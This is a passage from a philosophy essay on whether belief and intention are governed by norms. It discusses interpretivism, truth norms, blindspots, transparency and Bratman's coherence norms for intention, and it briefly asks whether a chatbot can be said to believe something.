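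In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett applied this to a thermostat. We can say that it believes the room is too cold, wants it to be warmer and therefore turns on the boiler. Dennett accepted this description but admitted that we gain very little from it, because we already know how thermostats work. A lectern is a worse case. If we said that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we would correctly predict that it will stay where it is, but we already knew that it would.

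Dennett thought there was no sharp boundary between the thermostat and us. A thermostat's "belief" that it is too cold is hardly about rooms, since the same device could control the temperature of a fish tank. If we gave it cameras, a way of ordering fuel and a concern for the people in the house, we would have to credit it with increasingly specific beliefs to predict what it did. It would never suddenly acquire real beliefs in place of pretend ones.

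When we take Dennett's intentional stance, we work out what something "ought" to believe, but this "ought" need not express a norm. If a train left York at nine, it ought to be in London by eleven, but we don't mean that the train has an obligation. When a thermostat leaves the boiler off in a cold room, we stop treating it as rational and look for a loose wire. So on Dennett's account, an attributor can be wrong about what a subject believes, and the subject need not be answerable for anything. A normativist will reply that the thermostat has no beliefs precisely because it isn't answerable for anything.

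### The priest and the deacon

Curry invented a case to show that a deacon and a priest may disagree about what a parishioner believes without either being mistaken. The parishioner, a Catholic, asks sceptical questions about the resurrection and says at bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". She also goes to mass every Sunday and says the creed. The deacon thinks she doesn't believe in the resurrection. The priest thinks she does, because he regards taking part in the life of the church as the surest sign of belief. The two men agree about everything she does, thinks and feels.

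Davidson would have said that one of them must be wrong. He allowed that two interpretations could state the same fact in different ways, as 32°F and 0°C do, but he thought that the interpretation that made the parishioner most intelligible would settle what she believed. For Dennett, the better interpretation is the one that better predicts her behaviour. If both men predicted it equally well in the long run, there would be no further fact about which of them was right, though Dennett expected such ties to be very rare.

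Curry doubts that any one standard governs all attributions. People attribute beliefs to predict and understand each other, but also to pass judgement, to make others conform and to impress their friends. They also seem to use different models of belief. Curry cites Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith on how culture affects the way people learn to attribute beliefs, and Shannon Spaulding on deep disagreements between people who have the same evidence. According to Curry, interpretivists must therefore either give up the idea that norms of interpretation help to determine what people believe, or accept that different norms do this in different contexts. In either case, what the parishioner believes may depend on who is attributing the belief.

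Curry prefers to give up the norms. Each attributor has a model of what someone with a given belief is like, and the attribution is true if the subject's dispositions match that model closely enough. The parishioner's dispositions match the priest's model but not the deacon's. The deacon might have good reason to change his model, for instance if the model made him a worse counsellor, but this would not show that he had been wrong about her.

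An obvious worry is that people could then make their attributions true by adopting a convenient model. Curry imagines a priest who counts somebody as believing in the resurrection if they support the right football team and don't laugh when his toupee slips. Curry replies that nobody's model is that unusual, because people teach and correct each other and because such a model would be useless. That explains why we don't meet such priests, but if we did, we would surely say that they were wrong about what their parishioners believed, or that they weren't talking about belief. Curry therefore needs some limit on what counts as a model of *belief*. He says it must be a model of taking the world to be a certain way, which limits what the word means and need not be a norm.

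The case may also show less than Curry thinks. He points out that if the priest and the deacon described the parishioner in detail, they would agree that she was sceptical but reverent. They disagree about whether to call this "believing". Many words, such as "bald", have borderline cases on which competent speakers can differ. So an interpretivist could treat the parishioner as a borderline case of belief and keep a single standard for the clear cases.

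### Mölder's reply to Beisecker

Mölder tried to find a standard between Davidson's ideal interpreter and Curry's individual attributor. In *Mind Ascribed* (2010) he proposed that people have the mental states that are "canonically ascribable" to them. An ascription is canonical, roughly, if it fits the available evidence about as well as possible and would not need revising. He rejected the ideal interpreter because nobody has complete evidence or could calculate which ascription fitted it best, so ordinary ascriptions would almost never meet that standard.

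Beisecker (2017), in *Whither Normativity?*, objects that Mölder says far too little about norms. On Beisecker's view, a believer is essentially something that we can judge to be right or wrong about how things are, and an account that doesn't explain why we may judge it this way is not an account of belief. Beisecker also thinks that people are fairly rational *because* others have interpreted them, held them to standards and trained them to do better, whereas Davidson and Dennett think we must assume that people are rational before we can interpret them. On this view, somebody can behave very irrationally and still have beliefs, because the standards still apply to them.

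Mölder first replies that his principles describe what people need to take into account *if* they want to ascribe mental states, as a recipe describes what to do if they want a cake. Such advice describes a way of reaching a goal and doesn't bind anyone who doesn't share that goal. Beisecker's side could answer that we can't opt out of ascribing beliefs to each other. Mölder's second reply is that the principles can't be norms in any case, because nobody could violate them. Someone who failed to ascribe mental states in the canonical way would not be a canonical ascriber.

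The second reply doesn't work. A canonical attributor can't go wrong, but a law-abiding citizen can't break the law either, by definition, and the law still applies to citizens. An ordinary attributor can fail to do what a canonical one would do. The first reply is better, even if we can't opt out of attributing beliefs. Nobody can opt out of eating, but "you ought to chew your food" may still be advice for people who don't want to choke.

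Beisecker's claim about training matters more for our question because it concerns the believer rather than the person attributing the belief. If it is true, some standards do bind believers, for much the same reason Sellars gave in describing how parents teach their children to speak. But the claim is partly about how people *become* rational, and a dispositionalist can accept that part. Training gives people new dispositions, and it remains open whether anything beyond those dispositions makes the standards bind them.

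### Attributions that change people

A father tells his daughter, who has just taken her brother's toy, "You know that's not fair." She may not have known it, but after hearing this often enough she will. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, argues that much of our talk about beliefs and desires works this way. On her "regulative view", knowing how to attribute mental states is primarily a skill in shaping one's own mind, and helping to shape other people's, according to shared norms. These norms govern what to believe on given evidence, what to want, and what to do in view of what one wants and believes.

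She compares this to chess. A good player can often see what an opponent is planning, but only because both have learned the same rules and strategies. If the opponent makes a senseless move, the player assumes that one of them has made a mistake, rather than looking for private rules that would explain it. Similarly, if a friend believes something against all the evidence, we usually ask how he can possibly think so, and only rarely revise our theory of how he works.

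Psychologists have written a great deal about the difficulty autistic people have understanding others. McGeer supports her view by observing that other people have just as much difficulty understanding them. If attributing mental states only took a good theory of minds, she argues, people without autism should be able to apply theirs to autistic people. The observation is a good one, but a supporter of the theory view could reply that a theory based mainly on one group of people will work less well for another.

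On the regulative view, an attribution can go wrong in more ways. What the father says can be false when he says it and still be a good thing to say. It can also be unfair, if his daughter is too young to understand, or harmful, as when a teacher keeps telling a pupil that he doesn't really want to learn. These faults involve norms, and truth and falsity don't explain them. But they are faults in how one person treats another, like those of a bad promise or a cruel joke. The harm done by saying "you don't want to learn" doesn't show whether wanting to learn involves a norm.

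McGeer thinks norms bind the people who take part in the practice, but she also accepts that we can explain why a squirrel runs up a tree by saying that it fears the dog. To survive, an animal has to behave more or less as a rational agent would. It complies with the norms of rationality blindly, whereas people can state them, discuss them and try to follow them better. So her view supports a distinction between two kinds of subject to which we can usefully attribute beliefs. It doesn't support step (4), the conclusion that merely regular systems have no beliefs, unless we reserve "belief" for states that the subject can regulate as people do.

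### "It believes you are in Paris"

A woman in London asks a chatbot where to have dinner tonight. It suggests two bistros near the Bastille, with prices in euros, because she mentioned a trip to Paris earlier in the conversation. A friend reading over her shoulder says, "It believes you are in Paris."

The friend could be wrong in ordinary ways. For example, the chatbot may be helping her plan the trip. To find out, she could ask it whether she needs an umbrella this evening. A forecast for Paris would support what she said, and a forecast for London would count against it. She is looking for an interpretation that makes the chatbot's answers fit together, as Ben did with Ann. Unlike Dennett's remark about the lectern, hers lets us predict something we could not easily have predicted otherwise.

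What "it" refers to is less clear. The same model may be recommending restaurants to a man in Rome at that moment. If anything believes the woman is in Paris, it has to be something tied to her conversation, not the model, which serves all its users at once.

Some people would say that the friend has applied the word to the wrong kind of thing. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London argued that when a language model completes a sentence about the first person on the moon with "Neil Armstrong", we have really asked it which words are likely to come next in text like its training data. He did not mind people saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, because nobody takes this seriously. With chatbots, people may take such talk seriously and expect abilities that the system lacks. He also held that believing something, in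 the full sense, requires being able to revise the belief in the light of evidence from the world.

Shanahan was writing mainly about models that only continued a text. Developers have since connected chatbots to search engines and other tools, so a chatbot might now check a bistro's opening hours and change its answer. His warning about misleading people is still a good one, but we have to find out case by case whether a system can respond to evidence. The warning is also about the effects of saying "believes", and a true remark can mislead, so it doesn't follow that the friend has made a mistake.

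In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street examine two common arguments against attributing any mental states to language models. One is that the models' apparent abilities break down when the task changes slightly, and the other is that their training explains what they do without reference to a mind. They think that neither argument rules out all such attributions. They hold that ordinary usage gives us a reason to attribute undemanding mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to these systems, though further evidence could defeat that reason. They are more cautious about consciousness.

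This would make the friend's remark a correct use of "believes", provided belief is undemanding. Curry (2018) gives some support to that assumption in *Beliefs as inner causes*. He finds no good evidence that people who attribute beliefs are making claims about inner causes of behaviour, and argues that they may simply be describing a pattern in how somebody lives. But in a person the pattern includes feelings as well as actions, so the friend may be claiming less about the chatbot than she would about the woman. A normativist would reject the assumption altogether. So *Deflating Deflationism* can't settle the dispute between normativists and their opponents, because its conclusion depends on which of them is right.

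The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed the term "quasi-belief", which both sides could use. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour allows us to interpret it as having the belief, whether or not it really has one. The friend could then say that the chatbot quasi-believes the woman is in Paris, without deciding whether it really believes this. The term is useful, although an interpretivist may see no difference between a quasi-belief and a belief. It also doesn't solve the problem of the umbrella. We still need a reason to say that the chatbot quasi-believes she is in Paris, rather than that it quasi-believes she is in London and quasi-wants her to go hungry.

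The remark could also be a figure of speech, like saying that a car doesn't like cold mornings. It would be one if the friend took it back when asked whether she meant it literally. But if she pointed to the prices in euros and said that of course the chatbot thinks so, she would mean it literally, and her evidence would be of the kind people normally use. Dennett would say she is right. A normativist would also require her to show that the chatbot is answerable for its mistake.

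Suppose the woman now types that she is in London, and the chatbot apologises and suggests a restaurant in Soho. It has changed its answer when corrected, as one of McGeer's chess players would. But it may only be complying with the norm, as the squirrel does. The apology doesn't help us decide, because developers train chatbots on text in which people apologise so often that we should expect an apology in either case.

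## Whether belief is subject to a norm of truth

A lawyer may assume for the sake of argument that her client was at the scene of a crime, a novelist may imagine that he was, and a witness may believe it. If the client was at home all evening, only the witness has made a mistake. Yet all three treat the same thing as true, and the lawyer may act on it by checking how he could have left the building. So the difference can't be that people act on their beliefs but not on their assumptions.

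Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, point to two other differences. The first is that evidence tends to produce, strengthen and remove beliefs, whereas the lawyer can keep her assumption for as long as it helps her argument. They describe belief as "regulated for truth" in this sense. The second is the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. One of the two philosophers had earlier tried to derive this standard from the regulation, but both came to think that how an attitude is regulated need not determine how it ought to turn out. So they treat the standard as a separate part of the concept of belief.

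Philosophers often say that belief "aims at the truth". Ralph Wedgwood, one of the best-known normativists, points out that beliefs don't literally aim at anything, and he takes the phrase as a metaphor for a norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* traces the idea that this norm is constitutive, like the rules of a game, to him. If he is right, belief fits premise (2), the claim that a norm binds the subject wherever there is a difference between correct and incorrect. But philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say what the norm is.

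### What the norm would require

The simplest proposal is that, for any claim p, one ought to believe p if and only if p is true. Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007) argue against it in *Does thought imply ought?* by taking its two halves separately. Swindlehurst sets out their reasoning step by step in *The Knowledge Norm of Belief*.

One half of the proposal is that if p is true, one ought to believe p. This demands infinitely many beliefs, such as that one is less than two, that one is less than three, and so on. Some truths are also too complicated for anyone to grasp. If "ought" implies "can", then nobody ought to believe every truth, which contradicts the proposal. Mizrahi argues that "ought" does not imply "can" for beliefs, which would remove the contradiction. But the demand would still be absurd, since nobody is at fault for having no opinion about how many crumbs are in the toaster.

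The other half is that if one ought to believe p, then p is true. This means only that no one has a duty to believe something false. Suppose the cat is in the maple. It follows that Malcolm's dog has no duty to believe that the cat is in the oak, but not that it has a duty *not* to believe it. Similarly, I have no duty to whistle, but I do nothing wrong if I whistle. So the proposal requires far too many true beliefs and does not, by itself, forbid any false ones.

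Normativists often say instead that one ought to believe p *only if* p is true. This sentence is ambiguous in the same way as "you ought to take an umbrella only if it's raining", which can mean either that you don't need an umbrella on a dry day or that you ought not to take one. The weaker reading is just the second half of the original proposal. The stronger reading forbids false beliefs. Whiting, in *Should I Believe the Truth?*, avoids the ambiguity by saying that one *may* believe p if and only if p is true, which implies that one ought not to believe p when it is false.

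Wedgwood has proposed keeping the duty to believe truths but restricting it to questions that a person considers. These are the main candidates:

| Norm | If p is true | If p is false |
|---|---|---|
| One ought to believe p if and only if p is true | One ought to believe p | One has no duty to believe p |
| One ought not to believe p if p is false | Nothing follows | One ought not to believe p |
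| One may believe p if and only if p is true | One may believe p | One ought not to believe p |
| If one considers whether p, one ought to believe p if and only if p is true | Anyone who considers p ought to believe it | Anyone who considers p has no duty to believe it |

The ban and the permission share a weakness, since someone who believes nothing complies with both. This doesn't matter for premise (2), which needs only a norm that binds everyone who has beliefs. The rule against spearing likewise binds hockey players, even though people who never skate comply with it. But the weakness matters if we want the truth norm to explain why people should believe what their evidence supports. If Ann looks out at pouring rain and declines to form any opinion about the weather, she is unreasonable, although she runs no risk of a false belief.

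### Rain that nobody believes in

Wedgwood's restriction to questions that people consider solves the problem of infinitely many beliefs, but Bykvist and Hattiangadi have another objection to it. Their example is the sentence "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining." This could easily be true, for example, if a shower has just begun and everyone thinks it is still dry.

Suppose Ann now considers this sentence. Since it is true, Wedgwood's norm implies that she ought to believe it. But to believe it, she has to believe that it is raining. Then somebody does believe that it is raining, so the second part is false, and so is the whole sentence. The norm therefore no longer implies that she ought to believe it. If she goes back to thinking that it's dry, the sentence becomes true again, and again she ought to believe it. So she can never believe the sentence at a time when she ought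 to believe it.

Philosophers call such claims *blindspots*. Ann can believe the sentence, so her duty does not conflict with "ought" implies "can" as usually understood. Bykvist and Hattiangadi therefore rely on a stronger principle, that if people ought to do something, it must be possible for them to do it while the obligation still holds. The principle is plausible, because if I owed you ten pounds only as long as I didn't pay, it would be hard to see what I owed you.

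A ban on false beliefs avoids this problem. The blindspot is false whenever Ann believes it, so believing it violates the ban, and she can always comply by not believing it. Raleigh defends such a ban in *Belief norms and blindspots*. He accepts that whether the belief is forbidden can depend on whether she has it, but denies that this is a defect. Whiting's permission does a little worse, because it would allow Ann to believe the sentence only until she believed it.

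Swindlehurst proposes replacing truth with knowledge. On this norm, people who consider a claim ought to believe it if they are in a position to know it, and ought not to believe it if they aren't. Nobody is in a position to know a blindspot, because believing it would make it false. The norm also requires some beliefs, so Ann can't comply with it by looking at the rain and having no opinion. Swindlehurst admits that the norm raises unsolved problems about the logic of "being in a position to know". For instance, people may be in a position to know something without being in a position to know everything that follows from it.

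So blindspots don't refute normativism, because premise (2) requires only some norm for belief, which needn't be the one that Bykvist and Hattiangadi attack. But the truth norm that most easily survives their objections only forbids false beliefs, and that may be too weak for normativists' arguments that belief has a norm.

### Asking whether to believe

In *Normativism defended* (2007), Wedgwood argues from what it takes to have a concept or an attitude. He holds that the principles of correctness and rationality that apply to a concept or attitude define what it is, and that having a concept requires a disposition to conform to the basic principles. For example, someone with good eyesight who never had the slightest tendency to judge that ripe tomatoes were red would presumably lack the concept of red.

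A dispositionalist can accept that last point and say that the disposition is enough, without the principle. Wedgwood can reply with Kripke's objection that people are also disposed to make mistakes. But that objection concerns what makes a thought *true* of red things, and doesn't show that anybody ought to think truly.

Shah and Velleman offer an argument specifically about belief. People who heard the president say that Iraq was harbouring weapons of mass destruction might have asked themselves, "Should I believe that?" To answer, they had to ask whether Iraq *was* harbouring such weapons, and once they had settled this, there was nothing left to decide. Shah and Velleman call this feature *transparency*: the question whether to believe p gives way to the question whether p. Assuming and imagining lack this feature. A lawyer can know that her client was at home and still wonder whether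 to assume, for the sake of argument, that he wasn't.

Shah (2003), in *How Truth Governs Belief*, had already argued that truth is not just a goal that people happen to have when they ask what to believe. If it were, people who found that p was true would have to remind themselves that it is good to believe truths before concluding that they should believe p, and nobody reasons this way.

Shah and Velleman argue that people who ask whether to believe p are already applying a standard of truth, because they are using the concept of belief. This would explain why only the truth of p seems relevant to their question. A rival explanation is that people know beliefs respond to evidence, and therefore look for evidence when they want to form one. Shah and Velleman reply that people sometimes believe things because they would like them to be true, and that a link between belief and evidence loose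 enough to allow this is too loose to explain why only truth seems relevant. Their own explanation allows for wishful thinking, because wishful thinkers aren't asking whether to believe something, so the standard need not control what they end up believing.

The norm may not explain transparency, however. *The transparent failure of norms* (Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof 2019) argues that the only plausible norm connecting belief and truth is a permission to believe what is true, and that this permission can't produce transparency. If I'm merely permitted to believe p when p is true, then finding that p is true should still leave me to choose whether to believe it, just as learning that I may park somewhere doesn't settle whether I will. Wedgwood's stronger norm would settle whether to believe p, but it has the problem with blindspots.

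Wald also doubts that the norm can explain transparency. On the view Wald is criticizing, when we deliberate, it is *impossible* to believe something for reasons unrelated to its truth because doing so would be *irrational*. But people do irrational things all the time. A man who accepts that he ought to stop smoking can light another cigarette without difficulty. If the norm of truth were like other norms, he could also decide to believe that smoking was harmless while admitting that he ought not to believe it.

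A simpler explanation is that people who ask whether to believe something are trying to find out whether it is true. A person looking for the station doesn't need a further reason to take the road that leads there. Shah and Velleman could object that this makes truth an optional goal again, whereas people can't choose to ask what to believe with some other goal in mind. But that limit may come from the question they are asking rather than from a standard that obliges them to do anything.

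### The kings of Assyria

In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) accepts that people often ought to have true beliefs but denies that this has anything to do with the nature of belief. Doctors, for example, have a moral duty to be right about how to cure their patients, and Papineau himself wants to be right about when Tottenham Hotspur are playing. Drivers also have a moral duty to be careful, but nobody infers from this that there is a special "automotive" kind of obligation.

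Papineau thinks there is nothing wrong with having a false belief when nothing depends on it. For example, Ann might be mistaken about the names of the kings of ancient Assyria, or the number of blades of grass on Papineau's lawn, and keep her opinion to herself. A false belief can even do some good. Papineau describes a man called John who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. John feels well, is confident that he is healthy and doesn't take the test for it. His false belief spares him a great deal of distress, and Papineau says he has done nothing wrong at all.

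We would still call John's belief unjustified. Papineau compares this with calling a chess move "best". Suppose your best move is to move your queen, but you don't care about winning and losing would badly upset your opponent. It doesn't follow that you ought to move your queen. "Best" here means best for winning, and "unjustified" means formed in a way that is bad for avoiding error. When we use either word, we assume that the goal is worth pursuing, which it usually is.

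Papineau adds that a special norm of truth would be hard to weigh against anything else. He doubts that the norm bears on what John ought to do if we can't say, even roughly, how bad a false belief would have to be to outweigh months of fear.

A normativist can reply that John has two questions to answer, one about what to do and one about what to believe. His fear of distress is a reason not to take the test, but if he already had the result, it would not be a reason to think the test was wrong. The two kinds of reason don't have to be weighed against each other, because they apply to different questions. This seems right about John, and Papineau acknowledges that the people in his examples avoid evidence but don't ignore evidence they already have. He explains this by saying that natural selection has made us match our beliefs to our evidence, much as it makes us blink when something flies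 towards our eyes. Even someone who had bet a lot of money that they wouldn't blink could not help blinking, but it would be silly to say that they *ought* to blink.

This answers anyone who argues that we ought to follow the evidence because we can't do otherwise, but it doesn't rule out other reasons why we ought to. Papineau objects that such reasons usually describe a practice. He is willing to suppose that people hold each other to a standard of truth and refuse to call anyone a believer who isn't sensitive to it. But these would be facts about what people do and how they use a word. They wouldn't show that anyone ought to believe truly, just as the existence of a custom doesn't show that it ought to continue.

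Papineau imagines a community of "schmelievers". Perception gives them states that, like our beliefs, guide action and have the function of tracking the truth, but the community has no general requirement that these states be true. A normativist could say that the norm binds schmelievers even though they take no notice of it. Papineau would answer that this only repeats the claim he denies. Alternatively, the normativist could say that schmelievers have no beliefs. But if a schmeliever's state leads her to look for the cat in the oak when it is in the maple, it would be very odd to deny that she is mistaken about where the cat is.

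### Fallacies, tempers and sweat

In *Resisting normativism in psychology*, Rey (2007) objects to normativism as a view about science. He takes it to be the claim that an adequate theory of beliefs and similar states must involve considerations of value that natural science does not need. He thinks psychologists can use people's beliefs to explain what they do without such considerations.

Psychologists use beliefs to explain much that isn't rational. A roulette player bets on black because he believes that red has come up five times in a row. A woman hits her computer because she believes it has lost her work. A man's palms sweat because he believes he is about to be called on to speak. The beliefs explain what happened even though the bet rests on a fallacy, the blow serves no purpose, and nobody has a reason to sweat. According to Rey, such attributions are common and don't presuppose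 that people are rational. He adds that there is no unified account of the standards of rationality, so normativists can't say which standards are supposed to make a state a belief.

Wedgwood replies that believers need only have a *disposition* to be rational, and that other factors can interfere with it. The roulette player may be disposed to reason well about chance, even though something prevents him from doing so at the table. Wedgwood says the same about philosophers who reject a law of logic for theoretical reasons, since in the rest of their thinking they are usually still disposed to reason as other people do.

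The reply works well for occasional lapses but is less convincing for fallacies that most people commit most of the time. Like Smith's regular failure to carry, these fallacies raise the problem of why one tendency should count as the disposition and the other as the interference. Wedgwood can appeal to the norms themselves to answer this, but a psychologist looking for causes doesn't have to appeal to them.

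Rey's examples count less against a norm of truth than against a norm of rationality. The man's palms may sweat for no reason, but his belief that he is about to be called on can be true or false like any other. The fact that psychology can do without norms doesn't show that there aren't any. An engineer can explain why a car left the road without mentioning the speed limit, even though the driver was breaking it.

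### What "correct" means

In *Against Content Normativity*, Glüer and Wikforss (2009) distinguish two claims: that certain "oughts" follow from the content of a state, and that norms determine its content in the first place. They reject both without relying on psychology. Their argument against the first is that the link between content and correctness conditions is "normatively innocent". This is plausible because the content is the same for the lawyer, the novelist and the witness, but only the witness has gone wrong. Any "ought" here must therefore come from believing and not from the content alone.

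They also doubt that a truth norm for belief could guide anyone. Suppose Ann wants to obey the norm that she should believe it is raining only if it is. She first has to find out whether it is raining. Once she finds out, she already has a belief about it, so the norm can't help her form one.

Papineau has a good reply, although he rejects the norm himself. Ann can follow the norm indirectly, before she has made up her mind about the rain, by acting on advice such as "look out of the window first" or "ask someone who has just come in". But a person who merely wanted to know whether to take an umbrella would follow the same advice, so the reply shows only that a truth norm could guide people.

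Papineau, like other anti-normativists, takes "correct" to mean simply "true" when applied to beliefs. Shackel (2014), in *The Nought Belief Paradox*, points out that the principle "a belief is correct if and only if it is true" would then be trivial, which is why most philosophers who discuss it take "correct" to be normative. But anti-normativists accept that it is trivial. Fassio (2011) gives a more useful argument by comparing belief with the performance of a song, which is correct only if the performer plays certain notes in a certain order and rhythm. He thinks this standard implies how the song ought to be performed, and that the standard for belief works the same way.

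The comparison helps partly because "song" and "performance" are different words, whereas "belief" can mean either *what* somebody believes or their *believing* it. What Ann believes is true or false, and would be even if nobody believed it. Her believing it is a state, like having a cold, and strictly speaking is neither true nor false. Whiting reports that Bykvist and Hattiangadi suspect the principle is no longer obvious once "belief" means the believing and "correct" is a normative word.

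They seem to be right about this. Nobody would deny that what Ann believes is correct if and only if it is true, but that has no consequences for what she ought to do or think. It is much more interesting to claim that Ann *herself* is bound by a standard that she meets only when she believes truly, and people can reasonably deny this. We do say that she "got it right", but we also say this of someone who guesses the number of sweets in a jar, and someone who guesses wrong violates no obligation. Premise (2) therefore can't rest on the word "correct". It needs an independent argument, and the argument from deliberation is the best available one.

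### Concept and authority

Some of the disagreement disappears if we allow for a view between the extremes. On the *no-norm view*, the nature of belief implies no "ought", and people should avoid false beliefs only when they have a moral or practical reason to. On the *authority view*, anyone with a false belief has failed to do something they really ought to do, whether or not they or anyone else cares about the truth. On the intermediate *conceptual view*, calling a state a belief already means measuring it by a standard of truth, but falling short of that standard need not matter. This view treats "false belief" rather as Papineau treats "bad move" in chess.

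Laurier argues in *What does intentional normativism require?* that a judgement can essentially involve a normative concept and yet have no normative force, which allows for the conceptual view. If Laurier is right, evidence that attributions of belief have no normative force doesn't refute everyone who calls them normative. The conceptual view also fits much of what Shah and Velleman say, since they argue for a standard that people apply whenever they use the concept of belief.

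Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, argues against building a norm into either the concept of belief or the state itself. She contrasts belief with promises and tennis serves, which are what they are because of rules people have made. She finds it more appealing to compare belief to boiling, a state a liquid is in for purely descriptive reasons. Yet she accepts strong norms for belief, which people can't opt out of, and denies only that they come from the nature of the mind. If that is possible, someone can hold that people really ought to avoid false beliefs and still reject premise (2), because something could have beliefs without being bound by the norm.

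The three views differ most over a subject that can't respond to reasons. Malcolm's dog can respond to *evidence*, since it will probably run to the maple if it sees the cat there. But it can't consider whether what it saw was a good reason to change its mind, and we can suppose that responding to reasons requires this.

On the no-norm view, the dog's inability doesn't matter, because the dog has a false belief about the cat if its state has the right causes and effects. A creature whose states never changed in response to evidence might have no beliefs, but the reason would be that beliefs normally respond to evidence, not that the creature was exempt from an obligation.

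On the conceptual view, the dog can also have a false belief. The people at the window measure its state by the standard of truth when they say what it "thinks", and the dog doesn't have to understand that standard, just as a clock can be slow without understanding what "slow" means. A system with nothing but regularities could therefore meet or miss the standard, because the standard comes with the concept of belief and not from anything further in the system. Premise (2) is true on this view only if "binds" means no more than "applies to", and in that sense a norm can apply to a merely regular system. So it doesn't follow that such systems have no beliefs.

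Only the authority view puts in doubt whether the dog has a belief. If believers really ought to follow the norm of truth, and only a subject that can respond to reasons can be under such an obligation, the dog believes nothing about the cat. Papineau raised this difficulty in his half of *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney, 1999), where he lists animals and children among the problems for theories that explain content by norms. A defender of the authority view could say that responding to evidence is enough, but then the dog is under an obligation that it can never recognise. Or they could accept that the dog has no beliefs, but then they will probably have to say the same about a one-year-old who looks for her ball under the wrong cushion.

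## Whether intention is subject to norms of consistency

An intention can fail but can't be false, so a norm for intention can't simply be the norm of truth.

### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man going round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. Suppose the list and the record both say "butter", but the basket contains margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word to "margarine". The shopper can't correct his by changing the list, because his mistake is in what he did, or, as Anscombe puts it, in the performance.

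Many philosophers explain the difference by "direction of fit", saying that beliefs ought to fit the world, whereas the world ought to fit our desires or intentions. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, argues that the second half doesn't mirror the first. A false belief is always defective, but there is no sense in which the world ought to fit a passing desire to commit a murder, and the world can't respond to demands anyway. Anscombe also considers a man in Oxford whose list includes shark tackle, which no shop there sells. When he comes home without it, neither he nor Oxford has made a mistake.

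According to Frost, Anscombe was comparing a state with an event. The standard for a belief is truth, and the standard for a performance is success, meaning that the agent does what they had in mind to do. In another of Anscombe's examples, someone says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. Their thumb may have slipped, even if they had no false belief about which button was which. So mistakes in performance don't always result from mistaken beliefs.

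Frost explains both kinds of mistake in terms of *fallible capacities*, which people can exercise perfectly or imperfectly. Knowing that the cat is in the maple is a perfect exercise of the capacity to know, and falsely believing that it is in the oak is an imperfect one. Pressing Button B is an imperfect exercise of the capacity to do what one has in mind. On this view a mistake is more than the absence of success. A stone doesn't know where the cat is, but it makes no mistake because it isn't exercising a capacity to know. Frost concludes that such capacities are normative by nature, because they are directed towards one of their two possible exercises.

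This is a better account of the shopper than direction of fit, because it locates the mistake where Anscombe did. But a dispositionalist will ask what makes one exercise perfect and the other imperfect. Smith, who never carries when she adds, exercises some capacity every time she answers 115. Saying that it is a capacity to *add*, which she exercises badly, assumes the standard that dispositionalists have trouble explaining. Frost replies that no account based on infallible capacities captures the way knowing and merely believing seem to come from one source directed towards knowledge. This is a reason to accept fallible capacities if we already think the mind works this way, but it won't persuade someone who doubts it.

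The standard of success also leaves out consistency between intentions. Suppose the shopper's list includes both "buy butter" and "buy nothing made from milk". There is something wrong with his plan even before he goes shopping, because whatever he puts in his basket, he will fail to do something on the list.

### Catching the 9:00

The philosopher Michael Bratman has developed the best-known account of why intentions should be consistent. He regards intentions as parts of plans, which people use to coordinate what they do at different times and with each other. A plan that nobody could carry out is no use for this. So Bratman holds that a person's intentions should be consistent with one another and with their beliefs, and that people who intend an end should also intend the means they believe to be necessary.

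Ann can want to spend Saturday in London and also want to spend it at home, but she can't sensibly intend both. Bratman says that intentions, unlike ordinary desires, are under "distinctive rational pressures of consistency and coherence" (quoted in Metapsychology's review of his 2018 book, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*). According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people who ignore these demands show that they are bad at reasoning about what to do.

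Suppose Ann intends to catch the 9:00 train to visit her sister and believes she must leave the house by 8:30 to catch it. She knows it is 8:25, but she is reading the newspaper and doesn't intend to leave by 8:30. She has packed, bought a ticket and told her sister when to meet her, and she hasn't changed her mind about going.

The trouble is the combination of these facts about Ann, though there may be nothing wrong with any one of them. Her belief about when to leave is true, the visit is a good idea, and people are free to read the newspaper. She could become consistent by deciding to leave by 8:30 or by giving up the 9:00. She would also be consistent if she came to believe she could leave at 8:45, but she can't reasonably believe this just because it would suit her.

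The norm needs a small qualification. If Ben always gets Ann into the car at 8:30, she can rely on him and catch the train without intending to leave by then. So she is incoherent only if she also thinks she won't leave in time unless she intends to.

Ben, on the other hand, merely tends to catch the 9:00. He walks to the station after breakfast and gets on the next train, which is usually that one. He also knows that he has to leave by 8:30 to be on it. If he too is reading the newspaper at 8:25 and doesn't intend to leave by 8:30, he isn't being incoherent and doesn't have to change anything, though anyone who predicted that he would be on the 9:00 will have to revise that prediction.

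A dispositionalist can explain much of this contrast. Ann is disposed to look up the timetable, to refuse other appointments at nine o'clock and to jump up when she notices how late it is. Ben has no such dispositions, and a dispositionalist may say that intending to catch a train is just having them. Bratman agrees that intentions come with such regularities. But he thinks that Ann is also open to criticism when she doesn't do what someone with her intention normally does, and the dispositions alone don't explain why. Kripke similarly said that the relation of an intention to future action is normative, not descriptive.

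### Commitments without a practice

The philosopher Alan Millar tried to explain the criticism in *Understanding People* (2004), which he summarises in *Symposium on Understanding People*, by Pedrini, Millar and colleagues (2007). He argues that beliefs, intentions and participation in practices all bring commitments. A commitment in his sense bears on what people ought to do, whether or not they are determined to do it. Unlike a commitment in Brandom's sense, it doesn't depend on anyone keeping score.

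Suppose someone believes that Tom is going to a party, and that if Tom goes, Sally will go too. Millar says only that they ought to avoid believing both premises while either rejecting the conclusion that Sally will go or suspending judgement about it. They can discharge this commitment by accepting the conclusion if they consider it, or by giving up a premise. Millar doesn't say that they ought to believe Sally will go, because people can't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. It may also have been foolish to believe that Tom was going, in which case they ought to give up that belief instead.

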